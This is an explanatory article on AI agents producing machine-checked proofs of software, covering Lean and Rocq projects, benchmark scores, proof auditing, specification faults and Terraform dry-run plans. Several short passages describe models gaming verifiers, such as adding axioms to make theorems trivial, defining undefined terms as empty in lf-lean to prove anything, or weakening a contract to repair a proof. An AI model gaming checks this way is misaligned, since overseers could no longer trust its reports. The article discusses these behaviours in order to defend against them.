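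Most software isn't written in Lean, so proving properties of it in Lean requires a Lean model of the code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a pipeline in which two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate Rust code into such a model. Rust's ownership rules remove most of the need to reason about memory in the proofs. AI agents then write the proofs, the invariants and the contracts of internal functions. Lean checks all of this, so the agents don't need to be trusted. The translation from Rust still does, because an error there would produce a proof about a slightly different program.

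Some teams prove a design before any code exists. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers modelled the rules that stop users of the Monad blockchain from running out of money for fees. The Rocq proof exposed a bug in the design within a few weeks, when the design otherwise existed only as a written proposal. That proof covered only the model, and the team later proved that the C++ function doing the checks was equivalent to the model.

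### Kleppmann's argument

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model because its hallucinations do no harm. If the model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the agent tries again. In the acceptance formula, a is therefore 0 for the stated property, so resampling can only raise the chance of success.

The rest of the argument is about cost. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a person-day per line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than that, or at least they do for the developer, since users bear much of the damage. Kleppmann expects proofs to become cheaper than the bugs they prevent, so that developers eventually read generated code no more often than they now read a compiler's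 output.

The claim about hallucinations holds for the proof but not for the statement being proved. Kleppmann accepts this and expects the specification to become the difficult part. The claim also assumes that the model can't get around the checker, for instance by adding an axiom that makes the theorem trivial, so somebody has to audit the result. A model that never finds a proof does no harm, but it isn't useful either. When Kleppmann wrote, a specialist still had to guide the work. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a "project manager".

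### Proofs for 123 libraries

Within a year, agents were working on a much larger scale. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published proofs about the compiled code of widely used open-source libraries. Claude turned developers' existing fuzzing harnesses into formal specifications, then proved that, under the conditions in each specification, the library calls would not crash whatever bytes the harness received. This avoids the usual shortage of specifications, because every harness contains an implicit one.

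According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and total about 180 million lines, with a typical proof running to about 600,000 lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody has to because Rocq checked the proofs. They are about instructions for RISC-V, a family of processors, rather than the source code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They do depend on accurate models of the processor and Linux.

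The failed proofs were also useful because they exposed bugs. One led to the discovery of a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause an out-of-bounds write. Another exposed a bug in an image decoder that occurred only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory in use. Fuzzers would be unlikely to find this bug however long they ran, because they usually work with small inputs and a memory limit. Claude also repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

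The guarantee for the 123 verified libraries covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs, which include all their library code in one file. A proof about the RISC-V version doesn't carry over to the other processors that most phones and servers use, although a bug in the source code would often show up in both versions. Proving that an image decoder never crashes also doesn't prove that it returns the right picture.

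### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved something closer to what users want. Its proof was about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and quotes the researchers as saying that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol by any method.

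People and agents first agreed on what to prove, and human experts reviewed every specification. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents running Gemini 4 Carbon then described in Lean how the processor's instructions, registers and memory behave, and how Linux runs a program. One set of proofs shows that the protocol, as specified, is secure. A second, much larger set shows that the compiled program carries out the specification, instruction by instruction. Agents then audited the result and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

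The proofs cover the initial key exchange and the later key changes, which limit the damage if someone steals a key. Libnanews' *Signal* lists the properties as confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises. The low-level cryptographic functions are represented only by contracts, and the proofs assume that the functions satisfy them. Some of the guarantees also depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, as in nearly all modern encryption.

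Published counts of the proof's length differ. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines" in its summary. Tom's Hardware reports 1.2 million for the protocol and 5.3 million for the compiled program, which agrees with the total of about 6.5 million in Libnanews. The difference does not affect whether the proof is right. A more useful figure is the roughly 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that a reader has to trust. That is about 0.4% of the larger total, but three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel in 2009.

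To test the specifications, the researchers reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a copy of the code. The system proved the code insecure in both cases. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove it secure, which could also happen because the agents gave up. But two bugs are a small sample. Specifications that catch only about 22% of such bugs would still have a 5% chance of catching both.

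| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 123 libraries, compiled for RISC-V | libsignal, compiled for AArch64 (64-bit Arm) Linux |
| Proved | 239 entry points don't crash under stated conditions | Messages stay confidential and authenticated, with protection after certain compromises |
| Assumed | The model of the processor and Linux, and each proof's conditions | 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, and contracts for low-level cryptography |
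| Left out | Correct output, threads, other processors | The rest of the app, the phone, other builds |
| Proof checker | Rocq | Lean |

If an attacker added code to the Signal app that copied messages before encrypting them, the proof would still hold. The researchers told Tom's Hardware's readers that "the hard question is what to prove" once proofs are easy to produce, and that most of their effort went into specifications.

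### Why benchmark scores range from single digits to 100%

VERINA is a set of 189 small programming problems in Lean. When it was published in 2025, the best general-purpose model could prove fewer than 5% of the programs correct in a single attempt. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* now reports scores of 100% for Aleph, the company's own agent, and 96.8% for Aristotle, a rival from Harmonic. Scores also rose on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems. The first models tested on it solved at most one problem from start to finish, but by May 2026 the benchmark was close to saturation.

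On VeriContest, which uses problems from programming contests, end-to-end success rates were still below 10% in 2026. The solution to a contest problem is usually short but depends on a clever observation, so the proof has to establish that the observation is true, a step that proofs about simple functions don't need.

End-to-end scores also depend on several steps all succeeding. Suppose a model gets the specification right on 50% of tasks, the code on 80% and the proof on 20%. If these successes are independent, it completes only 8% of tasks. If a person writes the specification instead, the rate doubles to 16%. For a team that works this way, the relevant score is the one for proving a given specification, which is now very high on small functions.

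Results on either benchmark may not carry over to large programs. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that training AI to verify code is much harder than training it to prove theorems, because software is messier and mathematics has had settled rules for centuries. The work on libsignal and the 123 libraries shows that agents can handle real code when experts do the preparatory work, but a team without those experts shouldn't expect the same results.

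### Auditing a proof

A proof checker can report success even when the proof relies on something nobody proved. Every proof tool lets an author leave gaps, which is useful while the work is unfinished, so the first job in an audit is to list them.

| Tool | Common gaps | How to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume`, `{:axiom}`, functions without a body | Run `dafny audit` |
| Verus | `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` | Search the code |
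| Lean | `sorry`, new axioms, `native_decide` | Run `#print axioms` on the theorem |
| Rocq | `Admitted`, new axioms | Run `Print Assumptions` on the theorem |

Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and `native_decide` uses compiled code for a calculation that the kernel would otherwise check. Ordinary Lean proofs rely on at most three standard axioms, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's proof of that theorem, which took about eleven days, used only these three and contained no `sorry`. A list of a proof's axioms doesn't include the theorem's hypotheses, though. If a model adds the assumption that all weights are equal, the list stays the same but the theorem covers far fewer payments.

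Lean source files can run programs while Lean processes them. A malicious or faulty program could change what a symbol means or store a theorem without sending it to the kernel, and the build would still finish without errors. It is safer to export the finished proof as plain data and check that instead.

The Lean project's comparator tool automates this. A person writes a trusted file that contains the theorem's statement and a `sorry` where the proof should go, and the model supplies a second file with the full proof. The comparator then

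1. builds the model's file in a sandbox and exports the result;
2. confirms that the statement, and every definition it depends on, matches the trusted file;
3. confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms;
4. runs the exported proof through the kernel.

This is a better acceptance test for generated code than checking that the project compiles, because the person who writes the trusted file decides what the theorem means, and the model can't change it.

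The kernel itself may have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs like any other software. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. A presentation by Lean (2026) notes that disagreements between two kernels about a proof expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. Independent kernels can still share a mistake in the logic they all implement.

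The audit of the Riemann hypothesis proof in November 2026 went further than most software teams could. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with Claude. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five central theorems used only the standard axioms. A rebuild on an isolated machine produced an identical export of more than 61.5 billion bytes. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the export then passed several independent kernels. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

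People still had to confirm that the theorem stated the Riemann hypothesis. This was manageable because the project's only direct dependency was Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, whose definitions many people already use. A contract for a payment system has no comparable library of widely used definitions to build on.

### Where the proof stops

An audit of a program must also check that the proof applies to the code that runs. The Ethereum Foundation lists what it trusts in its verification of SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The list includes the official description of RISC-V, the tools that translate that description and the Rust code into Lean, any later processing of the translations, and the theorem statements and their hypotheses. Anyone who runs a program written in Lean must also trust Lean's runtime, the supporting code that handles tasks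 such as managing memory.

That last item matters in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime. The theorems about zlib were still true, but users of the program would have been exposed to the overflow.

FlashProve is an Anthropic prototype that produces evidence of which language model generated a reply. Its protocol exists as a paper, a Lean model and running code, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that the team doesn't promise that the three agree. The evidence can be checked with a slow Lean program that has a proof or a fast C++ program meant for daily use. Differential testing, with the verified Lean checker as the reference, found that the two agreed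 on every test case. This is good evidence of agreement, but the C++ checker has no proof of its own, so the two could still differ on an untested case.

A finished program still needs fuzzing and testing after it has been proved correct, because the tests exercise the real compiler, runtime and processor, which the proof may only have modelled.

### The cost of proofs, now and later

Proofs now take much less time to produce. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq, took six years, according to Tom's Hardware. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying realistic software. In 2026, parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks, as *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports. A port is easier than a new proof because the theorem and the main argument already exist, so the two times aren't directly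 comparable. Still, together with the four weeks for Signal, these times suggest that writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle for a well-funded team.

Checking a proof can also take a long time. A theorem about `split` takes moments to check, but two extra checks of the Riemann proof with Lean's official kernel were still running two days after the proof was released. A library that changes every day needs proofs that a build server can recheck quickly, perhaps by covering only the functions that changed and those that depend on them.

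A proof also has to keep working as the code changes. It should fail if a change makes its invariant false, as adding a minimum fee to `split` would, but it can also fail after a change that doesn't affect correctness. Solvers choose what to try next by rules of thumb, so a new variable name or an extra line can change Z3's search enough that it exceeds its time limit. The Lean presentation gives this brittleness as the reason Z3 was unsuited to verifying whole programs. The presentation is not a neutral source, but Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean in 2013, also created Z3.

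Upgrading the tools causes similar trouble. A new release of a solver may prove some conditions faster and fail to prove others. Lean proofs don't depend on a solver in the same way, but a later version of a tactic may search differently, and Mathlib's maintainers rename theorems. AdaCore's SPARK verifier for Ada programs addresses part of this problem by letting users limit the solver's steps instead of its running time, so that a slow machine gives the same result as a fast one. It can also store successful proofs and replay them.

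When an old proof breaks, the checker rejects code that may be correct, but it doesn't accept incorrect code, so repairing the proof is a suitable job for an agent. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports that agents reduce the effort of maintaining proofs as well as writing them. The agent should have no write access to the contract, since the quickest repair is often to weaken it. It also helps to pin the versions of the verifier, solver and libraries, and to upgrade them separately from any change to the program. If a proof then fails, the upgrade must be the cause, not an error in the payment code.

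The contract for `split` takes a few lines and an agent can probably supply the rest, so a proof is worth having wherever the function handles real money. A proof is much harder to justify for the screen that displays the shares, because its requirements change every month and a mistake there does little harm. A reasonable approach is to prove the small part that calculates and records payments, and to test everything around it.

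## Checking that the specification says what was meant

If the contract for `split` requires only one share per payee and shares that add up to the total, Dafny can prove a function correct for every payment even if it pays everything to the first payee. Even if no share can be negative, this contract allows 5,151 ways to split 100 cents among three payees entitled to equal shares. Requiring each share to be within one cent of its exact proportion leaves only three, in which one payee gets 34 cents and the others get 33. The function that pays everything to the first payee breaks this requirement, so it can no longer be proved correct.

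No verifier could have supplied the extra condition, because it comes from what the payment is for. Someone has to notice that it is missing, and several procedures can help with that.

### Five kinds of faulty contract

| Fault | Contract for `split` | What a proof then establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No postcondition | The function finishes without an error such as division by zero |
| Empty | The number of shares is at least zero | The same, because every list meets the condition |
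| Weak | The shares add up to the total | The money is all paid, perhaps to the wrong people |
| Contradictory | The total is both above and below zero | Nothing, because no payment meets the precondition |
| Misread | Each share is within one cent of an equal split | The function splits equally, whatever the weights |

A precondition can also be too strict and exclude the inputs on which a program fails. If the contract allows only payments whose exact shares are whole cents, the version of `split` that rounds each share separately can still be proved to meet it.

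Contradictory preconditions are dangerous because anything follows from a contradiction. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example in which a model had to formalise the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false conclusion became provable. Contradictory postconditions are safer, because no function can meet them. If the contract for `split` requires both equal shares for equal weights and the right sum, there is no valid way to split 100 cents among three equally weighted payees, and every candidate fails until somebody changes the contract.

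### How well models write contracts

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, had five models write contracts and proofs for 762 Rust tasks, using four different workflows, and compared the results with reference contracts. If P and Q are the model's precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ are the reference's, the comparison consists of four claims:

- P₀ ⇒ P: the contract allows every input that it should.
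- Q ⇒ Q₀: it accepts only right results.
- P ⇒ P₀: it allows no other inputs.
- Q₀ ⇒ Q: it accepts every right result.

If the first two claims hold, a program that meets the model's contract also meets the reference. Verus, the Rust verifier, accepted 7,081 programs that contained the required function. It proved the first two claims for 69% of them and all four for 47%. Only 42% passed every check, including a search for empty contracts and a comparison against known right and wrong results.

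The other 58% aren't all faulty, since a failed proof attempt doesn't show that a claim is false. But about a quarter of the accepted programs had firmer evidence against them, usually a concrete case that the contract classified wrongly. The contract was empty, with a postcondition that is always true, in only 1.4% of cases. Contracts more often left out a requirement. For example, one function had to return a shortest list from a collection, and its contract required the right length but not that the list come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

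A higher verifier acceptance rate didn't reliably mean better contracts. With the same model, one workflow got 20.6 percentage points more programs past the verifier than another, but their contracts matched the reference contracts about equally often. A review of 61 suspicious references found 36 probable defects. After one reference was repaired, 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to it.

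GPT-4o and the other models in this experiment are now well behind the best, so current models probably do better. Still, *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 98% of programming-contest problems but a correct contract for only 57%.

Some low scores partly reflect the difficulty of measuring specification quality. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a contract as good only if a prover model could prove that it accepts a set of known correct results and could not prove that it accepts any of a set of wrong ones. The best contract-writing model passed this test on 28% of the HumanEval problems. But the same prover could prove acceptance of all the correct results for only 30% of expert-written contracts, so many of the failures may be due to the prover.

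A model given faulty code may copy the fault into the contract. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that models given a requirement and an incorrect program wrote a valid contract consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. When a contract would have let the faulty program through, it was usually because the faulty code had influenced the contract, and less often because the contract was merely too weak. It is therefore safer to write the contract before the code, or to have a model write it without access to the code.

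### Accepted programs with almost nothing to prove

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a verifier's acceptance rate can miss. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a system from Li and colleagues (2025) in which a model writes a Dafny program and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three benchmarks, and Vempaty and colleagues sorted the results into three levels. At the first level, Dafny accepts the program. At the second, the program also has at least one postcondition. At the third, at least one postcondition is bound to the specification, meaning it names a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file. A short program checks this in under 10 milliseconds by reading the code.

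| Level | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny (share of all attempts) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Has a postcondition (share of accepted programs) | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Bound to a named specification (share of accepted programs) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that they would finish and would avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but it had proved nothing about their answers. The likely cause is the example in the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original system. It shows a method without a postcondition, followed by sample calls whose results Dafny checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues fault the use of acceptance rate to summarise such a system, not the system itself.

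Vempaty and colleagues warn that the 1.9% is easy to misread. A contract can be complete without being bound to a named specification. For example, a doubling function with the postcondition `r == 2 * x` has a complete contract, but it fails the third level because it names nothing from the specification file. A contract that does name a predicate passes even if that predicate is always true. A missing postcondition is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a missing name.

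Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which rejects any component that isn't bound to a named specification. Of the fully verified Rust programs it produced, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Weak predicates could explain some of these failures. For example, a predicate called `MaxCorrect` might require only that the result be at least zero, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass verification. But a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests would look the same, so weak predicates may not explain every failure.

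### Running the contract on wrong answers

A postcondition can often run as an ordinary program that receives an input and a result and returns true or false. For `split`, it could be:

```python
def ok(total, weights, shares):
    s = sum(weights)
    return (len(shares) == len(weights)
            and sum(shares) == total
            and all(abs(x * s - total * w) <= s
                    for x, w in zip(shares, weights)))

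ok(100, [1, 1, 1], [100, 0, 0])    # False
ok(100, [1, 1, 1], [33, 33, 33])   # False
ok(100, [1, 1, 1], [33, 34, 33])   # True
ok(100, [1, 1], [51, 49])          # True, but 50 and 50 is possible
```

The last line shows that the contract accepts shares of 51 and 49 when two equal payees split 100 cents, because each share is exactly one cent off. Replacing `<=` with `<` would rule this out, but the stricter contract would also reject the `split` function that passed the property-based test. For 4 cents and weights of 2, 3 and 3, the exact shares are 1, 1.5 and 1.5 cents. That function rounds them down to 1, 1 and 1, then gives the spare cent to the first payee, who was owed exactly 1. Whether this is a fault depends on what the company wants, so a person has to decide.

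Xie and colleagues automated this procedure with Post2Exe, a tool that translates Verus postconditions into Rust programs and runs them on wrong results. These results came from three sources: flawed programs written by a model, small mechanical changes to correct programs, and direct changes to correct results. The 1,006 problems averaged about 2,250 wrong results each. The tool found 60 incomplete postconditions in contracts that people had already reviewed. One was for a search for the first and last positions of a number in a list, which should return −1 if the number was absent. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8 because it did not rule out other negative positions.

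Post2Exe could convert only 85% of the postconditions. A condition about all integers, for example, would never finish running, so people had to review such cases by hand. The method also depends on which wrong answers are tested. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task that required pairs of numbers with no common factor. The model's contract checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. A test set would have missed this error if both numbers in every bad pair were even.

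Wang and colleagues measured such gaps by changing 943 contracts in known ways and running their test cases on each. The cases caught 391 of 394 preconditions that had become too strict and 334 of 415 postconditions that had become too weak. They caught none of the 72 postconditions that had become too strict, because the right results all came from a single reference program that still met the stricter condition. For `split`, the cases would miss a contract that always gives the odd cent to the first payee if every right answer in the test set did the same. Including several right answers to the same input would fix this.

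Dafny can also check examples without running the code. A test calls the method and asserts a result, and the verifier must derive that result from the contract alone. A weak postcondition therefore fails the test even when the code gives the right answer. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used such tests on 110 programs. Four contracts still had an overly weak precondition or an overly strict postcondition. Adding tests that the verifier should reject led Claude Opus 4.5 to correct all four.

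A program can work correctly and still have a poor contract. Vempaty and colleagues checked the contracts of 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and hidden tests. They ran Post2Exe on the postconditions and compared the preconditions with a reference. Only 41% of the programs passed these checks.

### Changing the program instead of the answer

Mutation testing can measure how thorough a contract is, just as it does for a test suite. A tool makes a small change to a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the contract doesn't cover whatever changed. For instance, if the contract for `split` has only the sum condition, a version that ignores the weights would still verify.

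Some gaps in a specification are deliberate, such as not saying who gets the leftover cent when an amount doesn't divide evenly. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, a 2024 thesis, describes a method that uses a project's existing tests to help judge whether a gap is a mistake. If a changed program satisfies the contract but fails the tests, whoever wrote the contract probably forgot a condition. The method helped confirm 13 blind spots in one formally verified open-source project and 21 in another.

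A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the altered program may still meet the contract but need different loop invariants. If the program and contract are based on the same misreading, mutation may not reveal it. For example, if `split` and its contract both ignore the weights, every mutant could still fail verification, giving a perfect score.

The same test works for assertions inside a program. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) counts an assertion as useful if it always holds when the correct program runs and fails in faulty versions. Without special training, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored 0.63 out of 1 for holding on correct runs but only 0.26 for exposing faults. Typical weak assertions resembled "the length of this list is at least zero". Training on assertions that passed both tests improved these scores.

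### Comparing independent readings

Formalising the request twice and comparing the results can also reveal a misreading. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes having the model write the two versions in different formal languages and accepting them only if a solver proves them equivalent. The model has to express the idea differently in each language, so it is less likely to make the same mistake in both.

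Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, builds a larger system, the Formal Context Protocol, around such comparisons. It separates conformance (whether the program satisfies a formal reading of the request) from fidelity (whether that reading matches what the request means). A solver can often settle conformance, but no algorithm can settle fidelity, because the request is in ordinary English. A concrete example can still show that a reading is wrong. For code, the protocol works roughly as follows:

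1. A model divides the request into single requirements, quotes the words behind each, and flags ambiguous phrases.
2. Two models separately write a formal reading of every requirement, without seeing the code or each other's work.
3. A solver looks for behaviour that one reading allows and the other forbids, and for inputs on which no result could satisfy every requirement.
4. The system runs the program on many inputs, concentrating on values near the limits in the request. Where it can translate the code into formulas, it also tries to prove each requirement for all inputs.
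5. It certifies a requirement only if the program satisfies both readings, the readings agree, and no conflict or flagged phrase affects it. Everything else goes to the author of the request as a failure or a question with an example.

One request was for the checkout function of an online shop. Shipping was free from $50, and adding items must never lower a customer's total. These rules conflict because $4.99 shipping brings a $49.99 order to $54.98, while adding one cent of goods lowers the total to $50.00. Three Claude models identified the conflict but wrote the code anyway. Haiku charged $4.98 for shipping on the $50.00 cart, Opus charged only 2 cents on a $49.98 cart, and Sonnet let the total fall. Each model wrote between 134 and 745 tests, and all three programs passed their own tests. The protocol exposed the conflict before any code was written. It produced questions about which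 rule should give way, whether the $50 threshold applies before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent.

Across ten such tasks, the three models' programs broke requirements 33 times, yet every program passed its own tests. Each task contained a planted contradiction that forced any program to break some rule as written, so the 33 violations are weak evidence of how often ordinary code is wrong. They do show that a model's tests reflect its own interpretation of the requirements. On nine of the ten tasks, all three models resolved the contradiction the same way, so comparing their programs would rarely have exposed it.

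The protocol itself wrongly certified three of the 33 violations, all in one task. A gift card could hold at most $500, any load of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus, and the program had to refuse a load that would exceed the limit. Read literally, the requirement allows a load of $495.01, and the bonus then takes the card over the limit. In both formal readings and all three programs, the bonus counted as part of the load, so the load was refused. The system had flagged the ambiguous phrase in one requirement, but the answer also affected a second requirement that it had not flagged.

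Shashank then added another reading that deliberately took the interpretation nobody had chosen. This removed all three false certificates but also withheld 12 of 87 correct ones, and a later rule reduced that number to 3. Shashank acknowledges that these repairs came after the failure was known and that all the models came from one company. New tasks might expose other shared misreadings.

Disagreement was more informative than agreement. In a separate study of hardware designs, all 45 disagreements between the two readings revealed real errors. When the readings agreed, they were right in nine cases and wrong in two.

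For short requests, telling the model to ask questions before it writes code may be enough. Shashank tried the protocol on small programming problems that had been made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. With the protocol, the model raised a solver-backed question on 34 of the 53 altered problems that the protocol could process. Without it, the same model, told to ask questions before coding, asked them on about 56 of 60 altered problems and on only 1 of 20 unaltered ones. A team can therefore start by having the model list conflicts and ambiguities, and not let it write code until a person has answered.

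### Comparing code, documentation and contract

If a program has a description in English, its contract should agree with both the description and the code. Stanford AI Lab's *Clover* checks each pair of these three items in both directions, for a total of six checks. In one, Dafny checks that the code meets the contract. In the other five, a model rebuilds one item from another, such as the contract from the description, and the system compares the new version with the original. It uses Dafny to compare contracts, unit tests to compare code, and a language model to compare descriptions.

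The researchers tried this with GPT-4 on 60 textbook programs, each with one correct version and three incorrect ones. A single run accepted 45 of the correct versions, and ten repeated runs raised this to 52. None of the 180 incorrect versions was accepted in either case. The true false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, and this estimate applies only to faults like those the researchers planted in short programs.

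Clover assumes that each item determines a single result for every input. The contract for `split` doesn't, because it lets any payee receive the odd cent. If the model rebuilds the code from the contract and gives that cent to the last payee, the comparison can reject a correct function that gives it to someone else. Clover can also accept a mistake that all three items share. If somebody mistakenly wrote "divide the payment equally" in the description, the code and contract may both match it.

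A lighter version compares only the requirement and the contract. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates the contract back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model judges whether the two texts specify the same behaviour. For the weak version of `split`, the translation might read "returns one share per payee, and the shares add up to the total", and the missing weights would be obvious. Amster and Baker also assembled 3,234 labelled pairs of requirements and formal statements for testing such tools. But Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus contracts in which model judges missed a quarter of the faults. The translation is probably most useful when a person reads it.

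### When an existing program is the reference

For translation and some kinds of optimisation, the existing program can serve as the specification, because the new version should do the same thing. A person then has to define what counts as "the same thing" only once for the whole class of tasks.

Theorem's *lf-lean* applies this to all 1,276 definitions and theorem statements in a textbook, translating them from Rocq to Lean. For each item, a program generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. A model writes the Lean version, a tool converts it back to Rocq, and the model proves that the result is equivalent to the original. The models completed 97% of the items without help. A person spent about 15 hours on six difficult items, and the models then finished the rest.

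The usual mathematical definition of equivalence was too weak because it treats any two true statements as equivalent, so "True" would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem therefore also required the parts of each statement to correspond. The grader also had to stop models from exploiting terms that the textbook leaves undefined. For example, if the textbook assumes that real numbers exist without constructing them, a model could define the set of real numbers as empty. That contradicts the textbook's assumptions, and from that contradiction the model could prove any translation correct.

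This approach preserves the original's mistakes. If the Python `split` loses a cent, a faithful Java translation loses it too. The approach would still catch the 32-bit overflow described earlier, because the Python version doesn't overflow. It can't check a new feature, since no existing program shows what the feature should do.

### Can people review the definitions?

In December 2025, Keles made much the same case for machine-checked proofs as Kleppmann. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) objects that although the proof itself needs no review, the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover do, and people find these hard to judge. A bug report is much easier to judge because anyone can run the input and see the wrong result. It also has to show only that one bad case exists, whereas a proof has to cover all cases, and a single mistaken definition can undermine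 it.

Keles thinks AI has made checking specifications more urgent. Readers could once assume that a verified compiler had a meaningful specification, because experts had spent years on it and others had reviewed and used it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what such reviewers can handle. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and the parts trusted. He also doubts that correctness has a single definition for user-facing parts of software, such as screen layouts.

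The main reply is that a proof greatly reduces what people have to read. For the Signal proof described earlier, the part a reader has to trust is about 0.4% as long as the proof. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a smaller case, in which Claude formalised the theorems behind a new cryptographic system. The arguments for them filled about 30 pages that nobody outside had reviewed. People checked the definitions and theorem statements, and Lean checked the proofs. Dalal found this significantly easier than checking every argument by hand, and the process also exposed an error in one of the system's privacy claims.

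But Dalal's account also supports Keles. Most of the human work went into the definitions, which needed dozens of revisions. Claude repeatedly swapped "for every" and "there exists", a change that is easy to overlook but can turn "every payee has an account" into "one account belongs to every payee". It also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, which made the security claims weaker. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions themselves and leave only the proofs to the model.

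A proof saves more reading when the program is much longer than its contract. The contract for `split` is about as long as the function, so somebody who can read one could read the other. A fast batch version could have thousands of lines and the same short contract, so a proof would save much more reading.

Keles's point about bug reports also suggests a way to review contracts. A tool can search for results that a contract accepts but a person might reject, and show them as examples. The person who commissioned `split` may not be able to read Dafny, but can say whether it is acceptable to split a dollar into 51 and 49 cents for two equal payees. The answer then becomes a permanent test of the contract.

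## Dry-run plans and policy rules for infrastructure changes

A developer can safely run a faulty `split` on a laptop, but a change that deletes a production database does its damage the first time it runs, so it has to be checked beforehand. Many infrastructure tools can forecast what a change would create, alter or delete, and a program can check that forecast against written rules.

### Configuration, state and real resources

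Terraform is declarative, which means that engineers describe the systems they want and Terraform works out the steps. It works with three things:

- the configuration, which is the set of files that an engineer or agent edits;
- the state, a record that links each entry in those files to a real object in the cloud;
- the real objects, such as a database at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

Every entry has an address made up of its type and name, such as `aws_db_instance.main`. The state links that address to one particular database.

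To make a plan, Terraform reads the configuration and the state, fetches the current settings of each recorded object from AWS, and matches configuration entries to objects by address. According to the *lifecycle reference* from HashiCorp, Terraform's developer, applying the plan creates an object for each entry that has none recorded and deletes each recorded object that has no entry. If both exist but their settings differ, Terraform updates the object in place where the provider allows it, and otherwise destroys it and creates a new one.

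### The renamed database

In the running example, an agent enlarges a database and also gives its entry a better name. Suppose the entry was called `main` and the database had 100 gigabytes of storage. After the edit, the file contains:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "payments" {   # was "main"
  identifier        = "payments-prod"
  allocated_storage = 200                 # was 100
  # other settings unchanged

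  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

`terraform validate` accepts this file because the file alone contains no error. It checks the syntax, the names of the settings and the references between entries, so it would catch a rename that left another entry referring to `main`. But it doesn't read the state.

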